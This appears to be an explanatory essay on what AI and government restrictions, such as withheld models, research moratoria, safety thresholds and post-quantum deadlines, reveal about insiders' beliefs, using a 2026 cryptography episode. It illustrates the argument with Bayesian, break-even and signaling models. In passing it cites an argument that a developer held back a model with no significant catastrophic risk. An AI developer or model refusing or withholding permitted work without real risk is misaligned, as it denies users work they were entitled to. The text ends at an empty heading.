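# What Precautionary Restrictions Reveal About Insiders' Expectations of Capability

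## What is being inferred when a restriction is read as a forecast?

A precautionary restriction is a deliberate limit on building, publishing, selling or releasing a technology, justified by possible harm. Scientists, companies and governments have imposed such limits on work ranging from atomic physics to artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders often treat a restriction as a clue to what the people who imposed it privately expect the technology to be able to do. They are reasoning from revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from their choices rather than their words. Someone who gives up money or speed to hold a technology back presumably thinks it can do something serious.

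On 2 December 2026, for example, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, told operators of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that should withstand a future quantum computer. An accompanying advisory listed older methods for operators to look for in their systems. The same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematical objects that protect much of the web's traffic, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought."

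As Constantin (2026) points out in *Prince*, the NSA's advisory never states that anyone has broken an algorithm. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, inferred a break from several details. The NSA flagged every elliptic curve except two larger ones, so its warning covered the common 256-bit curves. It did not flag RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It credited AI companies with "recent discoveries" and mentioned no advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary machines. It also accepted a hybrid of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, which looked like haste.

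Telling operators what to stop using is only loosely a restriction. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* had reported a clearer one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its models on mathematical problems whose solution might break encryption. Investors seem to have drawn conclusions too. *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, whose wallets depend on elliptic curves, fell more than 8 percent on 3 December, its biggest one-day drop in two years, before recovering part of the loss.

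None of these outsiders had seen the discoveries themselves. They tried to infer insiders' capability expectations from how the insiders acted. An insider is a person or body with non-public knowledge of a technology, such as a developer's staff or a government agency. A capability expectation is what someone believes a technology can do now, or will be able to do by a given date. The general question is when a restriction gives good grounds for inferring such an expectation, and how strong a conclusion it supports.

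### Four kinds of restriction, and who imposes them

A moratorium is an agreed or self-imposed halt to a kind of work, for a time or until conditions are met. Researchers can declare one among themselves, and managers or governments can call for one. Chen's instruction was a moratorium inside a single company. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) sets out the fields it covered, which include integer factorisation and discrete logarithms, the two problems on which most of today's public-key encryption depends. The US government wanted a wider halt. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption, and that the Trump administration asked them to pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did, while *Silence at NIST, Panic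 on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down. Whoever calls a moratorium usually knows the unpublished results and how quickly they came, and the speed is harder for an outsider to reconstruct than the results.

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available to a few users and then to more, or holds it back. The developer normally decides, and it has test results on a system that nobody outside has used. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use before the public saw them. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers a system that Anthropic keeps for itself, although it appears to be more powerful than the company's best named model. Governments also intervene. VandeHei writes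 that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without disclosing it. An outsider who notices a delay may therefore attribute it to the wrong party, and so draw conclusions about the wrong party's private knowledge.

An export control is a government rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, or requires a license for it. In the 1990s the United States applied such rules to strong encryption software, which it classed as a munition. Officials have intelligence about foreign rivals' capabilities that companies lack, but they often depend on a product's makers for information about the product itself.

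A safety threshold is a capability level at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. The developer both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's version dates from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company invoked it in August 2026 for an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Outsiders learned that the model was near or past a threshold, but not its scores or how near it was, which the company knew.

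### What insiders know that others do not

Private knowledge is easy to overrate. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that an employee's access is worth about as much as seeing everything a well-connected outsider will know 2.5 months from now. The figure is a guess, though company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median, and it would be larger for a reader without Buck's contacts. The gap has sometimes been wider. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model, and it kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months.

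Insiders' knowledge is also limited. Employees see little of competitors' unreleased work, and companies compartmentalize their own secrets. The response to ChatGPT surprised the people who had built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected. Insiders' private knowledge is therefore much more reliable about what their company's existing systems can do than about what future ones will do. A restriction based on a measured result deserves more weight than one based on an insider's forecast.

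Officials with classified access are in a different position because several companies may have confided in them, and they are also less free to explain themselves. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that those who know the details of the encryption findings are sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from "breadcrumbs".

### Four things a restriction may reflect

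Even a sincere restriction from a well-informed party can reflect more than one belief. Four beliefs matter most, and only two of them concern capability.

An insider may impose a restriction because of what the technology can do now. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies were restricting access to findings that already existed, and they declined to publish their methods.

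The government's request for a pause concerned a more distant capability. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A pause like this reflects a forecast, which outsiders can adopt without knowing its basis. The security expert Bruce Schneier did so in 2015 when, in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, he deferred to the NSA's apparent timetable for quantum computers over his own.

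Expected harm depends on what the world has at stake as well as on what the model can do. Chen reportedly told OpenAI's staff that a breakthrough involving encryption could "melt the internet". The same breakthrough would do far less damage once websites had moved to post-quantum methods, which the newly found weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they relax their limits after a wider migration, that would not mean their models had become worse at mathematics. People who agree about a model's abilities can also disagree about the harm it could do. For example, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for months although the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe.

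The last belief is how far the developer trusts its own safeguards against misuse, theft or accident. OpenAI made having the right safeguards its condition for resuming normal work on Astra. In the same week Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Such a slowdown is evidence about the company's defences, but only weak evidence of how capable any one model is.

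Weak safeguards can justify restricting a model while a more capable one is released. Suppose one model could help 1,000 would-be attackers, but its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so 10 get through. A second, much weaker model could help only 100, but its safeguards stop half, so 50 get through. If each attacker does equal damage, a careful developer would release the first model and restrict the second, and anyone who judged capability by the restrictions would wrongly conclude that the second was more capable.

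### How much a restriction should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, an outsider might give odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, that a developer has some strong capability. If the developer then announces a restriction, and such an announcement is three times as likely if the capability exists as if it does not, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

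Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 similar projects, 20 have the strong capability and 80 do not. Developers restrict 12 of the strong projects (60 percent) and 16 of the others (20 percent), so 12 of the 28 restricted projects are strong. Learning that a project is restricted raises the probability of strong capability from 20 percent to about 43 percent, which means the capability is still more likely absent than present.

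The 20 percent rate for ordinary projects matters as much as the 60 percent rate. If developers restricted 40 percent of ordinary projects instead, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the final probability to about 27 percent. If a company restricted everything it made, outsiders would learn nothing from its restrictions, even if its fears were sincere.

The ratio also depends on which hypotheses are compared. In the LessWrong post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) called the NSA's notice "a pretty strong bit of evidence" that AI had recently shown factoring, elliptic curves or both to be in P, the class of problems whose solving time grows only moderately with their size. A commenter asked whether the notice might equally mean that a security agency was close to a practical quantum computer. Either explanation would make an urgent notice likely, so distinguishing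 them requires other evidence, such as the NSA's mention of AI companies and the later joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI located the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. Neither piece of evidence establishes that factoring or elliptic curves are in P.

### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is a reason for a restriction other than a high capability expectation. Each one makes restrictions more common where no strong capability exists, and so pulls the likelihood ratio down towards one. The main ones are these:

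- Cost or scarce computing power: a developer may keep a model from the public because it cannot afford the chips to serve millions of users.
- Publicity: calling a product too dangerous to sell can advertise it, a suspicion that the marketing blog Six Pixels raises in *"Too Dangerous To Release" Is Becoming The New AI Marketing Strategy*, while granting that there may be real substance behind the claim.
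- Legal duty, or official pressure short of it: a developer may comply without sharing the worry, and The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* records one such request, over GPT-5.6.
- Commercial or diplomatic advantage: a company may reserve its best system for its own research, and a government may block sales to weaken a rival or to have something to trade away.
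- Habit: an organisation may simply apply a standing policy that predates the technology in question.

The NSA's usual practice bears directly on Valsorda's inference. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) explains that the agency typically recommends only one algorithm in any broad family, so leaving a method off the approved list does not mean that it is insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, as summarised by int08h, argued that the NSA had dropped P-256, the most widely used 256-bit curve, from its suite a decade earlier, so its absence in 2026 was weak evidence of a new break. Taken alone, the list has a likelihood ratio not far above one.

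The agency's departures from its usual practice are stronger evidence. Its standing policy would not have led it to accept a hybrid it had long advised against, or to announce that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in use. The joint statement then confirmed the broad inference that AI had found a serious mathematical weakness. There was less evidence for the narrower claim about 256-bit curves. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean that it is weaker than designed but still takes a lot of computation to attack. As of 7 December, neither the government nor the companies had named an affected algorithm.

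## How strong a belief does a costly restriction imply?

Revealed preference began as an attempt to do without beliefs. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining people's preferences by their choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and any reference to mental states. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost the same, the shopper by definition prefers apples, and the economist need not ask why. The approach was influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists never accepted its radical form, and Samuelson may later have abandoned it too.

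The standard objection to revealed preference is that choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain likely, or may think it unlikely but be wearing an expensive suit. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion. He argues that its defenders turned a fair concern about testing economic theories into a needless ban on mentioning subjective states. The ban works especially badly in game theory, where a player's best move depends on what the player expects others to do. Guala defines preferences as "belief-dependent dispositions", so a change of belief can change a person's choice without changing their underlying aims.

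Outsiders who try to learn about capability from a restriction therefore have one observation and two unknowns, the insider's belief and what the insider stands to lose. They cannot work out the belief without assuming something about the loss, but once they do, they can calculate a limit on the belief with simple arithmetic.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of a restriction to the party that imposes it, L the loss if the feared harm happens, and e the share of that loss the restriction would prevent. Let p be the insider's probability that the harm will happen without the restriction. The insider expects to lose pL without the restriction and C + (1 − e)pL with it. Restricting is worthwhile if the second amount is no more than the first, which simplifies to p ≥ C/(eL). C/(eL) is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of harm at which the restriction is worth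 its cost.

Suppose a developer gives up $1 billion to delay a product. The harm it fears would cost $100 billion, and the delay would prevent half of that. The break-even probability of the harm is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. At 2 percent the developer expects to lose $2 billion whether it delays or not. At 5 percent it expects to lose $5 billion without the delay and $3.5 billion with it, so it delays. Outsiders can infer from the delay that the developer's probability is at least 2 percent, but not whether it is 3 percent or 90 percent.

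Regulators do a similar calculation when they cannot estimate what a rule will achieve. Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw US federal regulatory review from 2009 to 2012, calls it breakeven analysis, in which the agency asks how large the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. An outsider can start from the fact that someone imposed the restriction and work backwards to estimate how large a benefit they expected.

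The result depends heavily on the stakes. The table shows the break-even probability for a restriction that costs $1 billion.

| Loss if the harm happens | Restriction prevents half | Restriction prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The greater the harm a restriction is meant to prevent, the weaker the belief it implies. A developer that fears a $10 trillion catastrophe should pay $1 billion to halve the risk even if it thinks the catastrophe has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening. An expensive limit on a modest hazard is much better evidence that insiders think the hazard is real.

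The probability in the formula is also a probability of harm, and a capability can exist without causing any. In *bitcoin and quantum computing*, Narula (2026), who runs MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, multiplies an illustrative 10 percent chance that a quantum computer able to break Bitcoin's signatures will exist by 2030 by a 50 percent chance that Bitcoin will not have upgraded in time. The result is a 5 percent chance that Bitcoin stops working. By the same arithmetic, someone who acts on a 5 percent probability of harm and gives the defences an even chance of failing must put the probability of the capability at 10 percent or more.

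Declining a restriction sets an upper bound on the developer's belief. If the developer in the example refuses the $1 billion delay, and the other assumptions hold, the probability it assigns is at most 2 percent. Two decisions together can give both a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the developer accepts the $1 billion delay but rejects a $3 billion one that would have prevented 80 percent of the loss. The extra $2 billion would have prevented a further $30 billion of loss, so rejecting it makes sense only if the probability is below about 6.7 percent. The developer's belief then lies between 2 and about 6.7 percent.

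### Reading beliefs off a budget

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this reasoning to government spending. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* describes a talk in which he put the cost of a bioterrorist plague killing 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gave an implied annual probability of 1 in 500,000. For an asteroid strike killing 1.5 billion people, the same method gave 1 in 769 million, although astronomers put the annual chance between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million.

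Posner thought the real probabilities were higher than these figures and that the government was therefore spending too little. He did not conclude that officials believed the figures. The figures reveal beliefs only if officials weigh costs against expected losses, and Posner complained that they had not done so properly.

Even for careful officials, 1 in 500,000 would be a minimum. The calculation leaves out e, which amounts to assuming that the research would prevent the attack completely. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 50,000. Reason's writer also objected to the figure for C, because intelligence work, military operations and general biotechnology protect against plagues too. The writer guessed that counting them would imply a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, or 50 to 500 times Posner's figure.

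The value of L is just as open to dispute. Insurance Journal (2017) notes that Posner's book valued a human life at $2 million, while the US government had used figures as high as $9.1 million. Using the higher figure makes the loss from an asteroid strike more than four times as large, which lowers the implied probability by the same factor.

The implied probability also depends on how long the protection lasts. Posner (2006) points out in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected loss, not the total. If the developer's $1 billion buys ten years of protection, the 2 percent is the probability over the whole decade, or about 0.2 percent a year.

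### Mosca's inequality and the early tail

Some precautions take the form of a deadline, which outsiders may mistake for a forecast. Moves to post-quantum encryption are the clearest case. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems holding long-term secrets had to change well before large quantum computers existed. The NSA announced its own plans for such a move the same year. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they are able to.

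Mosca's inequality expresses this in years. Let x be the time a secret must last, y the time needed to migrate to new encryption, and z the time until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. An organisation that must keep secrets for 10 years and needs 7 years to migrate is safe only if z is at least 17 years. If it starts migrating at the end of 2026, it sends its last secret under the old encryption in 2033, and that secret must hold until 2043.

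An organisation that starts at once may still think a break by 2043 is unlikely. Suppose that starting now instead of waiting costs an extra $1 billion, and that it would prevent half of a $100 billion loss if the break came within 17 years. Starting now breaks even if the organisation gives such a break a 2 percent chance. Its full forecast might be 5 percent within 17 years, 20 percent within 30 and 50 percent within 45. It would then start immediately, because it would expect to save $2.5 billion by spending $1 billion, although its median date for the break is 2071. An outsider who inferred a median date of 2043 from the early start would be 28 years too early. Starting now reveals only the early tail of the organisation's forecast, which is the small probability it gives to the soonest dates.

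Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues for haste on the same grounds. Valsorda writes that even if a code-breaking quantum computer were unlikely to be built in our lifetimes, that would be irrelevant, because users want far better than even odds of being secure. Cryptographers tolerate very little risk. One reviewer objected to a scheme that gave an attacker a 1 in 537 million chance of success after an enormous amount of computing, because cryptographers usually aim for about 1 in 4.3 billion. People who work to such standards will act on very small probabilities, so an outsider can learn little from their precautions about how likely they think a threat is.

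Published forecasts show how far apart the tail and the median can be. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked experts when a quantum computer would be able to break today's public-key encryption. On an optimistic reading of the answers, which assumes faster progress in quantum computing, the average was about 14 percent within 5 years and 34 percent within 10. On a pessimistic reading, it was 19 percent within 10 years. The report still concluded that many organisations might already face an intolerable risk. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, who gave 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15, which puts the median between 10 and 15 years away.

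In early 2026 Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set a 2029 deadline for the company's own migration. Physics World reports that Google's researchers estimated it would take 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to break a 256-bit elliptic curve, and that the company's best processor had 105. The researchers also warned against expecting gradual progress, because advances come from overcoming obstacles to scaling. Narula's 10 percent estimate for 2030 came from a remark by one of the researchers on Google's paper. A 10 percent chance is enough to explain a 2029 deadline, even if nobody at Google thought a machine that could break the curve was more likely than not by then.

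Deadlines for digital signatures are easier to interpret because x drops out. Traffic recorded today can be decrypted later, but an attacker can forge a signature only once a code-breaking computer exists. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which requires federal agencies to adopt post-quantum encryption in their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* (Goldberg and Voci, 2026) infers from the 2031 deadline that the government sees a "non-negligible chance" of a code-breaking computer around that time. It doesn't give a most likely date, and the deadline wouldn't support one.

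An earlier deadline need not mean faster progress on quantum hardware, because Mosca's inequality applies whatever breaks the encryption. A mathematical attack would shorten z, the time until the encryption can be broken, just as a quantum computer would. Lynn (2026) reports in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* that large technology companies began urging faster migration after the AI companies' findings had reached the US government.

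### What outsiders do not know about costs and stakes

The worked examples use exact values for C, e and L, but real outsiders have only ranges. Suppose an outsider can say that a restriction cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and would prevent between $10 billion and $500 billion of loss. The break-even probability is then anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent, which is too wide a range to settle most arguments about what the insider believes.

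Sometimes insiders have not done the calculation either. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites a count for 2023 in which 36.7 percent of US rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits". In the same article, the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner warn that agencies may be relying on unquantified benefits with no way of knowing whether these exceed the costs. An outsider can still calculate a break-even probability for such a rule, but it may not correspond to any belief an official ever held.

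Insiders may also reject the test itself. Boslough (2019), writing about defence against asteroids, notes that some people find it too restrictive when the planet's future is at stake and would spend more on prevention than the probability-weighted loss. An insider willing to pay ten times the expected loss would accept the developer's $1 billion delay at a probability of 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent. Many environmental agreements include the precautionary principle. Sunstein explains that one of its central aims is to protect against harm that science cannot yet establish, so a body that follows it may restrict without any estimate of p.

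The relevant costs and losses are those that fall on whoever decides. If a company could lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, it would have a selfish reason to spend $1 billion to halve the risk of a $100 billion loss only if it thought the loss at least 20 percent likely. Strict liability that made it pay for the whole loss would lower that threshold back to 2 percent, so legal liability makes restraint more common and less informative. Publicity has a similar effect. If a delay costs $1 billion but earns $0.9 billion worth of reputation, its net cost is $0.1 billion, and the break-even probability falls to 0.2 percent. If the law would fine the company $1.5 billion for going ahead, it saves money by restricting even if it thinks the harm is impossible.

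### Groups, vetoes and binding rules

The people who make a decision in a company or government can disagree about the probability of harm. Suppose five people share the decision about the $1 billion delay, and they put the probability of harm at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3 percent. If any one of them can impose the delay, it goes ahead, because one of them is above the 2 percent break-even point, even though the median estimate is only a quarter of that. If a majority had to agree, the delay would imply that at least three of them put the probability at 2 percent or more, and if all five had to agree, it would imply that all of them did.

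The voting rule therefore changes how far a restriction should move an outsider's estimate. Suppose that each member judges the risk high enough to restrict 60 percent of the time when a dangerous capability exists and 10 percent of the time when it does not. A restriction by one person deciding alone then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If any one of five members can restrict, and their errors are independent, the group restricts 99 percent of the time when the capability exists and 41 percent of the time when it does not, so the ratio falls to 2.4. If three of the five must agree, the group restricts 68 percent of the time when the capability exists and 0.9 percent of the time when it does not, so the ratio is about 80. But the members will have read the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes, which brings both ratios back towards 6. The calculation also leaves out differences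 in values, since the most cautious member may simply care most about the loss.

Outsiders often do not know the voting rule and can easily mistake one person's view for the whole body's. Narula's post at first attributed the 10 percent chance to Google's paper, but Narula corrected it because the paper made no such claim.

Officials who carry out a government restriction may be following someone else's judgment. Sunstein, in *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, explains that internal documents bind federal agencies even when they disagree with parts of them. In 2010, one such document set a central value of $21.40 for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, within a range from $4.70 to $64.90, and a 2013 revision raised the central value to about $36. An agency that used either figure in a rule was not necessarily stating its own opinion, but outsiders could look up the value the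 government placed on the loss, which they usually have to guess. Executive Order 14412 binds agencies in the same way, so an agency that meets the 2030 deadline reveals nothing about its own staff's view of quantum computers.

### Comparing one actor's choices

Outsiders can avoid many of these problems by comparing what the same actor did in two similar cases. Suppose a developer gives up $2 billion to hold back one model but will not give up $0.5 billion to hold back another, when both models threaten the same loss, L, and a delay would prevent the same share of it, e. The developer's probability of harm is then at least $2 billion/(eL) for the first model and at most $0.5 billion/(eL) for the second. Dividing one by the other removes eL, so the developer must think harm is at least four times as likely from the first model, however large the loss is. An unusual aversion to risk also cancels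 out if it applies equally to both decisions.

A change of mind allows a similar comparison over time. Valsorda had been drafting an article that told engineers to adopt post-quantum key exchange immediately but to take their time over signatures, which are large and awkward to fit into existing systems. In April 2026 Valsorda urged them to adopt the new signatures immediately too, because the target had moved from 2035 to 2029. Users had no more to lose than a few months earlier, so the reversal reveals a new belief about dates. But Valsorda admits to not understanding all the physics and defers to experts, including those at Google. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, moved its own target to 2029 after the same research from Google and the quantum company Oratomic. The three 2029 targets rest largely on one body of evidence, so an outsider who treated each as separate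 evidence would overcount it.

Cases where the stakes are alike are also hard to find. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) observes that a society facing several possible catastrophes has no simple way to decide which ones to avert. Precautions compete for the same money. A developer that has just paid for one long delay may release its next model because it cannot afford another, even if it considers the second model just as dangerous.

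The order in which an organisation tackles its problems can also reveal its expectations, since the same people set the priorities with the same resources. Cloudflare noticed that Google had put quantum-safe authentication, which includes signatures, ahead of protecting recorded traffic. Recorded traffic is at risk even if a quantum computer is distant, while signatures are safe until one arrives, so Cloudflare concluded that Google feared one could arrive as soon as 2030. Earlier progress on encryption could explain part of this ordering. Google's Chrome browser already supported post-quantum encryption, and Goldberg and Voci report that over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network used it by June 2026. With much of that work done, authentication was the largest job left, and Google might have put it first even if it expected a quantum computer some years after 2030.

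## When is an announced restriction informative, and when is it cheap talk?

The break-even calculation assumes that an insider restricts a technology only to avoid harm. But a developer that announces a restriction knows that investors, rivals and officials will draw conclusions from it, and may be counting on that. Economists distinguish between costly signals and cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that informs others because it would not be worthwhile for a sender who lacked the quality in question. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. Most announced restrictions contain both. When a developer withholds a model and calls it dangerous, it gives up sales, but the explanation costs it nothing.

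### What makes a signal work

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of costly signals. It models an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Some applicants will produce 1 unit of value and the rest will produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

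Suppose the bar is 1.5 units of education. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise the wage by 1, and so gets no education. A more productive applicant spends 0.75 for the same raise, gains 0.25, and so gets the education. Education then sorts the applicants perfectly, although in this example it makes nobody more productive. Any bar between 1 and 2 has this effect. With a lower bar everyone would get the education, and with a higher one nobody would, so the employer would learn nothing.

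Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs the weaker type more. A high cost alone is not enough, because if the education cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it and the employer could not tell them apart. Spence adds that a signal may work for one kind of ability but not another, because its cost may fall with the first and not the second. Similarly, a company might withhold a model because of how useful it is to hackers, regardless of its general intelligence.

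Spence's job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers rely on the cost of the signal instead. AI companies make announcements to the same public several times a year. Outsiders can compare a company's past warnings with what its models turned out to do, which gives the company some reason to be truthful even when an announcement is costless.

### Why a weak developer can copy restraint

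Withholding a product tends to fail Spence's condition, which requires that a signal cost the stronger type less. The main cost of withholding is lost revenue, and a developer with a strong product loses more revenue than one with a weak product.

In a simple game, two developers have models that no outsider has seen, one strong and one weak. Releasing the strong model would earn $100 million and releasing the weak one $10 million, because customers soon find out how good a model is. A developer that withholds its model sells nothing, but it gains $20 million from investors and new recruits if the public believes the model is strong. Releasing the strong model also brings an expected loss, D, from misuse. The weak model is harmless.

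The weak developer earns 10 by releasing and 20 by withholding, so it gains by copying a strong developer that withholds. The strong developer earns 100 − D by releasing and 20 by withholding, so it withholds only if D exceeds 80.

Suppose first that D is 50. The strong developer earns 50 by releasing, which is more than any reputation could bring it, so it releases. A rational audience will therefore conclude that a withheld model must be weak. The weak developer then gains no reputation by withholding, so it also releases its model and earns 10.

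Now suppose that D is 120. The strong developer would lose 20 by releasing, so it withholds whatever the public thinks, and weak developers can imitate it. Say there are 100 developers, of which 20 are strong, and that a reputation is worth 20 times the probability the public assigns to the model being strong. If all 80 weak developers withheld too, that probability would be 20 percent and the reputation would be worth only 4, so weak developers would go back to selling, which earns them 10. They do equally well either way when 20 of the 80 withhold, because half of the 40 withheld models are then strong and the reputation is worth 10. An outsider who sees a model withheld should raise the probability that it is strong from 20 to 50 percent, a likelihood ratio of 4.

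The result changes if 60 of the 100 developers are strong. Even if all 40 weak developers copy them, the reputation is worth 12, which is still more than 10. Every developer withholds, and outsiders still see a 60 percent chance that a given developer is strong. So restraint is least informative when people already think the capability is likely, because a weak developer can then pass for a strong one with little risk of disbelief.

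A restriction is also better evidence when it brings the developer little publicity. Suppose D is 95 and the reputation gained by restricting is worth only 8. The strong developer withholds, because it would net only 5 from release, while the weak developer releases, because it would get 10. The restriction then separates the two perfectly. Mark Chen's instruction to OpenAI's staff, which The Information reported, looks more like a low-publicity restriction than a widely announced one.

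D still depends on how likely the developer thinks misuse is. People who argue over whether Anthropic needed to delay Claude Mythos are in effect arguing over how large D is.

### How an outside test restores the signal

Suppose the public gives credit only to developers that let an independent evaluator examine the withheld model. A strong developer spends 1 on the examination, while a weak one would have to spend 15 to get a result that looked strong. Copying the strong developer would then net the weak one 5, less than the 10 it can earn by selling, so it releases its model. In general, the test must cost the weak developer more than the 10 it would otherwise gain by copying instead of selling. The strong developer nets 19 from withholding, so it withholds if D exceeds 81, almost the same threshold as before.

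A test that cost both developers 15 would also deter the weak one, but it would discourage some honest restraint too, because the strong developer would then withhold only if D exceeded 95. A test that costs nothing can work if weak models fail it more than half the time, because copying then brings in less than 10 on average.

However, an evaluator's report provides little evidence about D. It shows that a model is strong, but the developer may still be wrong or insincere about how much harm the model would do. The test only rules out developers that had no strong model to withhold.

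### What "too dangerous to release" can convey

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and that the message can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

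*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course, sets out a standard cheap-talk model that adapts easily to AI. Imagine that a model's danger lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The public wants its estimate to match the truth. The developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too high, because danger implies capability and capability attracts money. If the public took the developer's reports at face value, a developer whose model stood at 50 would report 60. The public would learn to discount such reports, so the developer cannot credibly report a precise number.

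Two vague messages can still be credible. The developer calls a model "not dangerous" if it lies below 30 and "dangerous" if it lies above. The public estimates 15 on hearing the first message and 65 on hearing the second. A developer whose model is exactly at 30 would like the public to estimate 40, and both estimates miss that by 25 points, so it does not care which message it sends. Developers with models below 30 prefer the first message and those with models above 30 prefer the second, so none of them gains by lying. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, five distinct messages could be credible. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, the public would learn nothing from its messages.

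This developer's warning covers 70 points of the scale and its reassurance only 30, so the warning is less precise. The reverse is true of a developer that wants to look 10 points safer than it is, perhaps because it fears regulation. It would draw the line at 70, and its warning would raise the public's estimate to 85. "Too dangerous to release" is more informative from a company that would rather not have said it, so an outsider should first ask which audience the company is trying to please.

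Cheap talk conveys no information when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A developer that cared only about its share price would call every model dangerous if investors always paid more for its shares when its models seemed dangerous. Wolitzky notes that even when cheap talk could convey some information, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them meaningful.

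Comparisons are easier to believe than absolute claims. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no motive to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer that wants to seem formidable might likewise be believable when it says its model is more dangerous in hacking than in biology. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a slight preference for selling one good could decide what the seller says. A developer with a cybersecurity product to sell would have such a preference.

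### When silence should look bad

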